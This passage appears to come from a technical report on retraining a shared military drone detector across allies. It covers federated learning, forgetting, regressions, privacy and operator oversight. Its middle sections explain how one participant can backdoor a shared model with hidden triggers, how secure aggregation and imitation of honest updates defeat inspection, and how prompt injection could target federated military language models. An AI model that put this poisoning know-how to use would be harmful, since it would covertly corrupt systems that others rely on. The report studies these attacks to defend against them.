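Here p and q are the shares of a category in two partners' data, and the sum runs over all categories. The distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no category in common. If half of A's images show tanks and half show trucks, while half of B's show trucks and half show launchers, the distance is 0.71.

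| Experiment | Participants | Training alone | Federated averaging | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military drone images (*Federated Learning for Object Detection*), precision score | 4 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Satellite and aerial images (Zhao and colleagues), accuracy | 135 | 20.6% | 62.3% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10, distance 0 (Jimenez and colleagues), accuracy | 30 | – | 66.1% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | 30 | – | 63.4% | 70.5% |
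| CIFAR-10, distance 0.75 | 30 | – | 58.9% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, distance 0.9 | 30 | – | 43.2% | 70.5% |

Even with identical mixes, accuracy dropped by about four points. The drop grew slowly up to a distance of 0.5 and then sharply, so partners may do well with moderately different images but badly if each sees its own kinds of target. Training was also slower when the mixes differed, and at a distance of 0.9 the participants needed 15 rounds to reach 90% of their best accuracy, compared with five for identical mixes.

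Differences in image quality reduced accuracy much less in the same study. When Jimenez and colleagues added different amounts of random noise to each participant's photographs, accuracy stayed near 66%. This is mildly reassuring about cameras of similar type, but random noise is a poor substitute for snow, darkness or a thirtyfold difference in resolution.

Specialised algorithms can recover some of the lost accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, SCAFFOLD, which corrects for the copies drifting apart, raised accuracy from 62.3% to 68.8%. But two other methods designed for dissimilar data, FedDC and FedDyn, fell to 10.9% and 15.5% with the same network, although both exceeded 50% with a simpler one. A force should therefore test the exact combination of algorithm and network at home, on data divided as unevenly as it expects in the field. *The Impact of Federated Learning on Distributed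 Remote Sensing Archives* (2026) found that synchronising more often also gave slightly better results than federated averaging on images of land use, but required a lot of communication.

No averaging method can teach a shared model a class that every partner has left out. *Federated Forensics* (2026) examined agencies that had to keep certain categories of material out of shared training. The shared model recognised none of the withheld categories in any run. A gated version, which let only the entitled agencies recognise those categories, reached 93.0% on them, 4.4 points below a version that ignored the restriction. B could protect its launcher data in a similar way, but A and C would still be unable to detect the launcher. The paper also notes that an agency with plenty of data may do slightly better on its own cases by training alone, so a large partner may have to accept slightly worse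 results on its own cases to help the others.

### Forgetting and its remedies

*Federated AI for building AI Solutions across Multiple Agencies* (Verma, Julier and Cirincione, 2018) reports an extreme case of forgetting. Each of ten simulated agencies held the images of one handwritten digit, and a single model was passed from agency to agency for training. After training at each agency, the model labelled every image as the digit it had just learned, so it was right only 10% of the time. The same kind of model reached 98.8% accuracy when trained on all the images together.

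Sending the detector to B for training on launchers alone would risk the same result. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. When Verma, Julier and Cirincione gave each agency 128 examples of every digit, about 2% of the data, accuracy rose close to the level reached when each agency held a random mix of digits. Handwritten digits are simple, however, and 128 pictures would cover far less of the variety among tanks in different terrain. Replay also requires A to share some of its tank images. Some researchers avoid this by training a second model to generate artificial examples of the old classes, but those examples also need checking.

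A second remedy penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Engineers estimate an importance F for each weight w and add a penalty to the training error:

total error = error on new data + (λ/2) Σ F(w − w_old)²

If one weight has an importance of 10 and another 0.1, changing the first adds 100 times the penalty of changing the second by the same amount, so training tends to learn the launcher by changing the less important weights. The setting λ controls the trade-off. If it is too low, the model forgets tanks, and if it is too high, the model never learns the launcher. The method needs no old images during retraining, but someone with access to them must first calculate the importance values. *Task-Agnostic Federated Continual Learning via Replay-Free Gradient Projection* (2025) uses gradient projection, which has a similar aim and restricts the direction in which training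 may change the weights.

Engineers can also freeze the old weights and train a separate module for the new class. The model's score for "tank" then stays the same on every image, but the label it assigns can still change. If a tank scores 0.7 as a tank and the new module scores it 0.8 as a launcher, the detector will label it a launcher. Engineers therefore still need to test the old classes.

Federated continual learning combines both problems, because several partners train a shared model while new tasks arrive. In *FedRAN* (2026), ordinary retraining lost more accuracy as the number of tasks grew, while two methods that froze the main part of the network kept more of their accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that updating only the last layer of a pretrained network gave accuracy comparable to full training in fewer rounds. But Jimenez and colleagues found that when partners differed most,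 pretrained networks in which participants updated only the last layers did worse than a simple network. Freezing therefore suits partners with overlapping classes but is risky when each partner sees different targets.

Verma and colleagues' 2019 paper suggests keeping several models and choosing among them according to where each input falls relative to the partners' training data. This completely avoids forgetting, but it depends on clear boundaries between the regions covered by each partner's data. The paper limits the approach to inputs with defined features, such as voltage and current, which rules out raw drone images.

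How researchers measure forgetting affects what they find. *HERO* (2026), a benchmark for federated continual learning, measures it as the drop from the best accuracy ever reached on a partner's test images for a task to the final accuracy, averaged over all partners and tasks. If tank detection peaked at 94% and ended at 85%, forgetting on that task is nine points. *HERO* also reports the accuracy of the worst-off tenth of partners, with a minimum of one partner. If three allies end at 92%, 88% and 60%, the average is 80%, but this second measure is 60%.

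### Regressions behind a better average

Researchers also call regressions negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test images that the old model classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong.

They found such flips even when the task had not changed. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting points, had almost equal error rates, but the second misclassified 6.44% of test images that the first had classified correctly. The table shows this result alongside those for two more realistic updates, and the effect of a remedy called focal distillation.

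| Change to the model | Error before | Error after | Newly wrong | Newly wrong with focal distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training run, same data | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 2.35% |
| Twice as many images per class | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 2.85% |
| 500 new classes added to 500 old ones | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% | 7.37% |

Doubling the number of training images cut the error rate by nearly five percentage points. The new model corrected the old model's errors on about 8.9% of the test images but introduced new errors on 4.0%. Starting from the old model's weights did not prevent these new errors, called negative flips. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) measures negative flips in models that engineers retrain repeatedly as they label more data, which is close to what happens in the field.

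Focal distillation adds a penalty when the new model's output differs from the old model's, with a larger penalty for training images that the old model classified correctly. It worked well when the classes stayed the same. When Yan and colleagues added classes, which is the case that matters most for the launcher, it removed less than a tenth of the flips.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) deals with updates that add classes. A class's margin is how far the correct answer's score exceeds the next best. As the number of classes grows, margins shrink and a small change in scores can reverse a decision. The method gives the new classes a score bonus during training and removes it afterwards, so the model must learn wider margins for the old classes. To protect accuracy on the new classes, the model also learns from the old version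 and from a new one trained normally on all classes.

On CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, the new method reduced newly wrong cases from 14.04% to 9.26%, which is still almost one image in ten. Error on the old classes rose from 33.27% before the update to 40.40% with ordinary retraining, but only to 34.32% with the new method. Error across all classes was also slightly lower with the new method. However, the method requires training images for every class and an additional full training run, and a field team may have neither the images nor the time.

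Yan and colleagues achieved a lower flip rate by averaging the outputs of 16 networks, which takes 16 times the computation. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes other methods that keep the old model running and choose between its answer and the new model's for each image. Either approach would strain the computer on a small drone. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes that an update can also make a model easier to deceive on images it still classifies correctly.

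Consider what this could mean for the three allies. Suppose they test versions 1 and 2 of the detector on the same 1,000 images.

| Class | Images | Version 1 correct | Version 2 correct | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 300 | 282 | 267 | 24 | 9 |
| Truck | 300 | 264 | 270 | 9 | 15 |
| Car | 300 | 270 | 273 | 6 | 9 |
| Launcher | 100 | 0 | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Total | 1,000 | 816 | 895 | 39 | 118 |

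Overall accuracy rises from 81.6% to 89.5%, and accuracy on the launcher class rises from 0% to 85%. However, errors on tanks increase from 18 to 33. This increase is hard to see even when the launcher class is excluded, because accuracy on the three old classes falls only from 90.7% to 90.0%.

The loss may also fall on one nation. Suppose C supplied 60 of the tank images, all taken over snow, and 18 of the 24 newly wrong tanks are among them. From version 1 to version 2, accuracy on C's tank images falls from 90% (54 images) to 60% (36 images), while accuracy on the 240 tank images from A and B rises from 95% to 96%. C would have good reason to refuse version 2 even though A and B would have good reason to approve it.

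The release gate should therefore limit newly wrong cases for each class and each partner, and testers should look at the individual images. Those images can show whether the model now confuses tanks with launchers or no longer detects vehicles in snow, two faults that need different repairs. Crews cannot rely on the model's uncertainty to warn them of these errors, because Yan and colleagues found that newly wrong images tended to have high uncertainty but that uncertainty did not clearly separate them from the rest.

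### What the benchmarks leave out

The experiments begin with labelled images. In the field, people have to produce the labels within hours, and they make mistakes with unfamiliar equipment. Benchmarks with thousands of correct labels therefore probably overstate what B can achieve in a week.

Benchmarks also simplify communications. Zhao and colleagues let a random ten of their 135 participants take part in each round, which imitates partners who are sometimes offline. But a jammed force may lose contact for days, and it may be the only one with images of the new target. Radio capacity matters even when the links work. One network that Yan and colleagues used has 12 million weights, which take up 48 megabytes at four bytes each. Sending it over a one-megabit-per-second link takes 6.4 minutes each way, so ten rounds take more than two hours. Sending 300 one-megabyte images once over the same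 link takes 40 minutes. Smaller detectors need less time, but for a small set of new images, secrecy is a stronger reason to use federated learning than saving bandwidth.

Federated averaging assumes that every partner starts each round from the same version. If C has refused version 2 and keeps training version 1, its changes apply to a model that A and B no longer use. Averaging the two versions can undo some of what either side has learned, and copies with different numbers of classes do not have the same set of weights. The allies need a rule for bringing a late partner up to date before they include its changes in the average.

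Benchmark images are also fixed, whereas an enemy can adapt to the detector. Sherpa.ai and Zhao and colleagues both drew their test images from the same collections as their training images. Once launcher crews learn that drones can recognise them, they can add netting, park under trees or build decoys, so a detector's score on last week's images may be a poor guide to its performance on next week's. Each new disguise requires new labels and another round of retraining, which could make the detector miss tanks it used to find.

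## Laboratory experiments on corrupted contributions and leaked data

An enemy who hides launchers from the detector may also try to change what the detector learns. Bad training data can come from a careless ally, from an intruder in an ally's network, or from an enemy who stages what the drones see. B's annotators may get tired and label trucks as launchers. An intruder could change the labels after B has checked them, or alter the model that B sends to A and C. An enemy in the field needs no access to any network. If its soldiers park convincing decoys under B's flight path, B may label them "launcher" in good faith and train all three forces' detectors to report decoys.

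Ordinary tests reveal corruption that makes a model worse in general. A backdoor is harder to detect because it leaves general accuracy unchanged and causes an error only when the input contains a feature that the attacker chose, called a trigger. Suppose an intruder has trained the detector to label any tank with a certain painted mark as a car. If no tank in C's test images carries the mark, the detector could find all 299 tanks and still miss every marked tank in the field. Even if one tank in a thousand carried the mark by chance, a test on 299 tanks would include a marked one only 26% of the time, and the testers would then see a single miss with no obvious cause.

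### How much damage a few bad contributions do

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, measured how much wrong labels reduce a model's overall accuracy. They divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits among simulated machines. On the corrupted machines, they replaced each digit's label with nine minus that digit, so 0 became 9. When one machine in ten was corrupted, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

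Labels that are all wrong in the same way teach the model a false pattern. One bad machine in ten can therefore do more harm than wasting a tenth of the images, which is the only loss expected under Verma and colleagues' rule for accepting a partner's data. The corrupted machines also sent updates of moderate size, which makes them hard to detect by looking for extreme numbers.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, studied hidden triggers. In their main image experiment, 100 participants trained a shared model on small photographs, and one corrupted participant tried to make it label cars as birds when the photograph had a chosen feature, such as a striped wall behind the car. In a second experiment, one participant introduced ten triggers at once into a model that predicts the next word in a sentence.

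| Experiment | Corrupted share | Effect on the chosen target | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, neural network (Yin and colleagues) | 1 of 10 machines | No hidden target | Fell from 94.3% to 77.3% |
| Wrong labels, simpler model (Yin and colleagues) | 2 of 40 machines | No hidden target | Fell from 88.0% to 76.8% |
| Altered model update, photographs (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | 1 of 100 participants, in one round | Almost 100% success | None |
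| Altered model update, ten triggers in text (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | 1 of about 83,000 participants, in one round | At least 90% success on each | Fell by less than 1% |

The trigger experiments worked because a participant in federated learning controls the model it sends as well as the images it trains on. When the corrupted participant changed only its training data, a single round did not introduce the trigger. In the experiments with photographs, altered updates from 1% of participants over many rounds had about the same effect as bad data from 20%. An intruder on B's training computer is therefore more dangerous than one who can only change B's labels. But in an alliance of three, each nation is a third of the participants, so bad data alone may be enough.

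The hidden behaviour faded as honest participants continued training, and faded faster when their images resembled the trigger images. It lasted longer when it entered a model that had nearly finished training. If a force retrains a mature detector for only a few rounds, the honest participants' images may not remove the hidden behaviour.

These experiments show that hidden triggers are possible, but not how often they would work against a drone's detector. Only the attacker had images with the chosen feature, and the near-perfect result on photographs comes from 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three images. Outside the laboratory, the AUKUS partners have tested attacks on robotic vehicles in a trial called TORVICE.

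### Rules that limit each partner's influence

Plain averaging lets one partner move the shared model as far as it likes, because a large enough number outweighs all the others. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits this influence. Three common rules are:

- The median takes the middle value for each weight.
- The trimmed mean removes an equal number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.
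- Clipping shortens any update that lies too far from a starting guess, then takes the average.

Suppose D and E join the alliance, and the five nations propose these changes to one weight: 0.10, 0.20, 0.24, 0.46 and 2.00. The last comes from E. The median is 0.24. The trimmed mean removes 0.10 and 2.00 and averages the other three, which gives 0.30. If clipping starts from zero with a limit of 0.60, it counts E's value as 0.60, and the average is 0.32. (With a whole model, clipping limits the length of the entire update instead of each weight separately.)

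The right answer is the average of the other four, 0.25, if E's update is corrupt, but the average of all five, 0.60, if E is honest and its images call for a large change.

| Rule | Result | Error if E is corrupt | Error if E is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Median | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Clipping | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

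In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, every machine held a random share of the same images, so no honest machine had unusual data. With one corrupted machine in ten, the median raised accuracy from 77.3% to 87.4% and the trimmed mean to 90.7%, compared with 94.3% when all machines were honest. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean needs an upper limit on how many partners are corrupt.

### When an honest partner looks like an attacker

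Different allies hold different kinds of images. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) created a similar difference in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* by sorting images of handwritten digits by label before dividing them, so that each participant saw only some of the digits. (A "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything.) In the runs with corruption, five of 25 participants copied the update of one honest participant, which gave that participant's data too much weight.

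| Participants | Plain average | Median | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None corrupt, similar data | 98.8% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| None corrupt, different data | 98.8% | 80.4% | 98.8% |
| 5 of 25 corrupt, similar data | 93.2% | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| 5 of 25 corrupt, different data | 92.7% | 64.3% | 91.5% |

The runs with corruption were shorter, so only comparisons within each row are meaningful. With different data, the median lost 18 points even without an attack. Some digits in that test were much rarer than others, and Karimireddy and colleagues attribute the low score to learning only the two or three most common digits. The median could just as easily filter out a launcher class that only B has photographed.

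Clipping did nearly as well as plain averaging in every row and, unlike averaging, it limits very large updates. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use. But they measured overall accuracy, so their results are not evidence that clipping prevents backdoors, and they describe hidden triggers as a challenging open problem.

They also proved a limit that applies to every rule. If a share δ of the partners is corrupt, and ζ² measures how far the honest partners' updates differ from their own average, there are cases in which the remaining error is at least

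constant × δζ²

where the error is the squared size of the correction that the model still needs. Further training and more computing power do not reduce it. The five-partner example shows why. The server receives the same five numbers whether E is corrupt or honest, so it must give the same answer in both cases. The right answers are 0.25 and 0.60, and any single number is at least 0.175 away from one of them. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same kind of argument, with two training problems that have different solutions but produce the same result under a robust rule. According to *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), no meaningful guarantee is possible at all unless there is some limit on how much the honest partners differ.

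A model large enough to fit every honest partner's images at once can avoid the limit. The honest updates then become more alike as training proceeds, and a corrupt one stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this typical of modern networks. The labels must be consistent, however, because the honest updates will continue to differ if the allies do not label the launcher the same way.

### What this means for an alliance of three

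With three partners, taking the median discards the value from any nation that differs sharply from the other two. If training on B's launcher images would change a weight by 0.90, and training on A's and C's images would change it by 0.10, the median is 0.10 and B's images have no effect on that weight. The rule would protect the alliance from an intruder in B's network, but it would also prevent the detector from learning to recognize the launcher.

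Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy would not help an alliance of three. They sort the updates into random groups, average each group and then apply the robust rule to the group averages, which are more alike than the original updates. With 24 honest participants in groups of two, this raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6%. Three allies could form only a pair and a single, and a corrupt partner would spoil one of the two groups, leaving no honest majority. Their formula would limit the three allies to groups of one, which leaves the updates unchanged. Their proof for clipping covers at most 10% corrupt partners, so an alliance would need at least ten members for the proof to cover one corrupt partner.

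If two of the three nations are corrupt, no rule can give a guarantee. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves this for any group in which at least half of the members may be corrupt. If half the members report −1, half report +1, and either half might be the honest one, the result would have to be close to both numbers to give a guarantee. In a group of two nations, one corrupt partner is enough to rule out a guarantee. Among three allies, a single intrusion could corrupt two that use the same labelling contractor or training software.

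Engineers designed much of federated learning for anonymous phones, but allies know one another and can ask questions. When B's update stands out, A and C can ask to see the images behind it. B has only 300, so one person spending ten seconds on each can look at all of them in 50 minutes. Checking only a sample is much less reliable. If three of the 300 images are corrupt, a random sample of 29 has only a 26% chance of including any of them. Nobody can inspect millions of weights the way they can inspect images. For a small and important new class, sharing the images is therefore safer than sharing only a model, if secrecy permits it.

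### What shared models and updates can reveal

Sending a model instead of images can still reveal some of what the images contain. One part of a network may multiply a pixel's brightness x by a weight and add a constant. When the model trains on one image and makes an error e, the weight changes in proportion to e × x and the constant in proportion to e. Dividing the first change by the second gives x. If the weight changes by 0.40 and the constant by 0.50, the pixel's brightness was 0.80. With many images, the same division gives only a blend of their pixels, so an update based on a few images can reveal more than one based on thousands. This is a concern for B's launcher images, which are both the most sensitive and the fewest in the example.

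A finished model can leak information too. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out details of its training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular image was in the training set, often by looking for unusually confident answers. A detector with a class for a particular launcher also reveals that somebody in the alliance has photographed that launcher.

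B can measure part of this risk before it releases a model. It could give a tester 100 launcher images, 50 from the training set and 50 similar ones that it kept out, and ask the tester to tell which were which using only the model. Guessing would get about 50 right, give or take five, so a score of 70 would be strong evidence of a leak. A score near 50 would mean only that this tester's method had failed.

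The best-known mathematical protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. It guarantees that changing one record alters the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. A smaller budget gives better protection but requires more noise.

The amount of noise needed depends heavily on what the allies want to hide. Suppose n partners each hold one number between −1 and 1 and compute the average. Replacing one partner's number can change the average by up to 2/n. To hide that change, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 × (2/n)/ε.

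| What the noise hides | n | Noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One partner among 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| One image among B's 300 | 300 | 0.009 |
| One nation among three | 3 | 0.94 |

With three nations, the noise is almost as large as the largest number any of them can send, so the average would be nearly useless. Hiding a single image needs much less noise, but it does not hide what all 300 images have in common, such as the existence of the launcher or the sharpness of B's camera. The table also covers only one number, released once. If ten rounds of training share the same privacy budget equally, the noise in each round is ten times as large.

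How much accuracy a real detector loses depends on the privacy budget, the number of images and the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that differential privacy for whole participants partly limited hidden triggers but made the shared model less accurate at its main task. A force considering the method should train its detector with and without the noise and compare accuracy class by class, because a class with 300 images has less data to outweigh the noise than one with 10,000.

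Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, consider similar dangers for large language models that allies train together. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a model's text input to make the model misbehave. They describe four scenarios: a user extracts secrets through repeated questions, a partner takes the shared model while withholding its own data, an attacker plants reasoning errors, or an attacker spreads false information. They propose exercises in which some models attack and others defend under expert supervision.

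The paper is a threat analysis that reports no experiments or incidents, so it cannot show how likely its scenarios are or whether the proposed defences work. It also uses its main term loosely, since the misinformation scenario involves altered training data and model weights, which is data poisoning. Its most useful point for the three allies is about a partner who withholds data. If C accepted the detector but withheld its snow images, A and B would have a detector that fails in snow, even though C had corrupted nothing.

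### Protecting secrets against inspecting contributions

Secure aggregation lets partners combine their updates without showing them to anyone. Suppose A, B and C want to average 0.10, 0.90 and 0.10. They first agree on random numbers that add up to zero, such as 7, −3 and −4, and each adds one to its own value. The server receives 7.10, −2.10 and −3.90. These add up to 1.10, so the average is 0.37, but the server cannot tell that B's value was unusual.

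The server therefore cannot compute a median or clip B's update, and its operator cannot ask B to explain it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this makes attacks easier, and in 2018 they described combining the method with checks for abnormal updates as a difficult open problem. They also found that even a server with access to the individual updates might miss an attack, because an attacker can train the altered model to resemble an unaltered one.

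In a small alliance, secure aggregation prevents inspection of individual contributions but provides rather little secrecy. With three partners, A can subtract its own value from the total to learn what B and C contributed together. If A and C share their values, they can calculate B's exactly, as can an intruder who controls both. With only two partners, each can always calculate the other's value.

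The allies could instead let a small joint team inspect B's images at B's site, so that no copies leave it. They could also use a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer where approved software can check each update without showing it to the operators. An enclave keeps the inspection secret but does not make the checks better at recognising an attack.

### Provenance, signatures and quarantine

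In May 2025, agencies from the three AUKUS members (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and New Zealand issued joint guidance on protecting training data, *AI Data Security* (US National Security Agency [NSA], 2025). The agencies recommend keeping a signed record of where data came from and every later change, in a database that permits additions but no silent edits. They also recommend cryptographic hashes (short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file) and digital signatures by the people who create or revise data.

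For the launcher images, B would calculate a hash of each file and sign the list of hashes. C would recalculate the hashes on arrival and discard any file whose hash did not match. This protects against an intruder who alters the images between B and C. It does not catch errors B made before signing, so B's photographs of decoys would still pass.

The agencies also advise users to consider requiring a formal certificate from anyone who supplies a model, stating that its training data contained no known compromised material. A supplier can honestly certify a model with a backdoor that nobody has found, because the certificate covers only known problems. A model may also be compromised before the alliance trains it on its own data, since many detectors start from a model that somebody else trained on images from the web. According to the guidance, an attacker could gain enough control over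 one large web collection to poison it effectively for as little as $60.

The agencies also call for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model. A model retrained in the field would therefore need both before every release. The agencies do not explain how to do this in a few hours, and their guidance reports no trial of its measures on a system that retrains between missions.

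They suggest that gradual changes in performance more likely come from changing conditions, and abrupt ones from an attacker. But Karimireddy and colleagues describe attacks that add a small, consistent bias in every round, which is hard to notice in any one of them. Conditions in a military operation can also change abruptly, as when a new type of launcher appears within a week. The speed of a change is therefore a reason to investigate, but it should not settle whether an attacker caused it.

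The allies can gain time for that investigation through quarantine, which means keeping new data or a new model apart from trusted ones until it passes the checks. NSA and its partners recommend steps of this kind, including removing suspicious data before training, flagging altered data for review, and stopping a training run if the database fails its certificate check. C could hold B's images in a separate store, check the signatures, inspect every image and train a trial version that no aircraft uses.

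If the allies discover corruption after release, they have to repair the model as well as delete the bad images, because its weights still contain what it learned from them. The safest repair is to return to a version from before the images arrived and retrain it without them. Each nation therefore has to keep its old versions, and a bill of lots would show which one to use.

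## Experiments on whether people can supervise a system that changes

A faulty version of the detector can pass the release gate by luck, or because nobody thought to test for the fault. Once that version is flying, the next safeguard is the operator who watches its output. Policies in the United States and other countries require human oversight of the use of force. But an operator can watch a screen without being able to change what happens, and Richard and colleagues warn testers not to assume that an operator's presence means there is oversight.

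### Measuring human control

Testers can break human control down into tasks and measure each one.

| What the operator must do | What testers can measure |
|---|---|
| Notice a wrong output | Share of wrong outputs that the operator questions |
| Reject it | Share of questioned errors that the operator overrules, and share of correct outputs overruled by mistake |
| Act in time | Share of those decisions that come early enough to change the outcome |
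| Know the limits of the operating envelope | Share of unsuitable scenes, such as snow, in which the operator stops relying on the detector |
| Stop the system | Share of stop commands that work, and how long they take |

Losses at each step add up. Suppose the detector makes 100 errors and the operator questions 80 of them. The operator overrules 90% of those, or 72, and acts in time on 75% of these, or 54. If 98% of stop commands work, the operator prevents about 53 of the 100 errors, and almost half still take effect even though the operator was present for all of them. Testers also need to count correct outputs that the operator overruled, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every error.

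Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices for military AI but did not assess supervision, partly because doing so requires experiments on people, which their collection did not cover. They add that operators can judge how far to rely on a system only if they know its level of performance. Each retraining can change that level.

### How a better model can make a worse team

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed that an update can make a model more accurate but its users less successful. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's label or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing.

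Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its answers would earn nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Its errors followed a simple rule. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square. The true labels were random, so nobody could get better at the task itself.

The game lasted 150 rounds, and halfway through an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors; for example, Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, after which Marvin made mistakes on objects it used to label correctly. A third group got the higher accuracy with the same error rule as before. The compatible update raised the team's score, but the incompatible one lowered it below the score of workers who got no update, because people had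 to learn a new pattern of errors.

An update that makes Marvin more accurate can still sharply reduce a worker's earnings. A worker who knows exactly when the old version errs accepts 80 of every 100 labels and earns $3.20. Suppose the new version's errors all fall on objects for which the worker has learned to trust Marvin's labels. If the worker carries on as before, 65 of the 80 accepted labels are right and 15 are wrong. The worker earns $2.60 from the right labels and loses $2.40 on the wrong ones, which leaves 20 cents.

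The workers in the game recovered as they learned the new pattern, but they saw the result of every decision immediately. Drone crews may never find out whether a detection was right, and if a force retrains its detector every two days, the pattern may change again before the crews have learned it. Marvin's errors were also easy to learn. In the longer version of the paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), workers found simple and consistent error patterns easier to learn than complicated or random ones, so a detector that sometimes misses tanks under trees is harder to learn than one that always fails on blue squares.

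Bansal and colleagues then checked how often ordinary retraining produces incompatible updates. They trained a first version on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and calculated a compatibility score, the share of the first version's correct answers that the second also gets right. The table gives each version's performance as the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

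| Prediction task | Type of model | Old version | New version | Old correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

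These scores are low partly because a first version trained on 200 examples performs poorly. When Yan and colleagues doubled the training images of a much better model, it kept 94% of its correct answers. In the three-ally example, version 2 keeps only 67% of version 1's correct answers on C's tanks in snow, so C's crews would have the most to relearn.

A new error does the most harm where people have stopped checking. Crews may miss a regression on tanks in the open if they have learned to trust the detector there, whereas a regression under camouflage netting does little harm if they already inspect every detection. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility for a particular user, counting only the cases in which that user trusts the model. A release gate could likewise include the heaviest testing for detections that crews say they no longer check.

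### Whether people notice an update

Crews can adjust to a new version only if they know they have one. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) tested whether people can tell when a model has changed. They asked 252 online participants to identify people in photographs from the American Civil War, with face recognition software that suggested matches. Each participant did eight searches, and the experiment switched at random between a model from 2017 and one from 2021. After each search, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

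Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it had not, even though the old model returned 378 candidates on average and the new one 20. They relied mainly on how accurate the results seemed. But nearly every search used a different photograph, which changes the results even when the model stays the same, so a crew that watches the same stretch of road every day might do better. Even so, a force should not rely on crews to notice a change when it could show the version number on the screen.

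Telling people about an update does not ensure they judge it well. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and avoided lava. After each round of corrections, the software offered an updated agent and warned that updates could make it better or worse. Some participants saw the old and new agents side by side on the grid where they had just made corrections, while others saw them on the grid where the two agents' scores differed most.

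When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the familiar grid judged it correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the grid with the largest difference. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking crews whether they liked a briefing would not show whether it worked.

For the shared detector, B would prepare the crews better by showing them tanks that version 1 found and version 2 misses than by showing them how well version 2 finds launchers. B might naturally choose the launcher briefing, but it resembles the familiar grid because it shows what the retraining was meant to fix. The testers already have images of the missed tanks from their count of regressions, so using them would take little extra work.

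People may also keep their old opinion of an AI after seeing it make errors. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates the chance that a person changes their stated expectation of an AI at all from how much they change it when they do. If the average expected accuracy among 100 operators falls by three points, all of them may have lowered their estimates slightly, or ten may have lowered theirs by 30 points while 90 ignored the evidence. The second case is more worrying, but the average is the same in both.

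### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice despite evidence that the advice is good. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer.

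People with almost no background in AI switched their answers to follow the AI's advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a little background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners. Crews who have had a short course on the detector may be at that stage. But the measure counts every switch, including switches to the right answer, so it measures willingness to follow advice more than error.

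Participants also learned whether the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. This changed how often they switched by less than two percentage points. An on-screen notice that version 2 is still being tested might therefore do little to make an untrained user careful.

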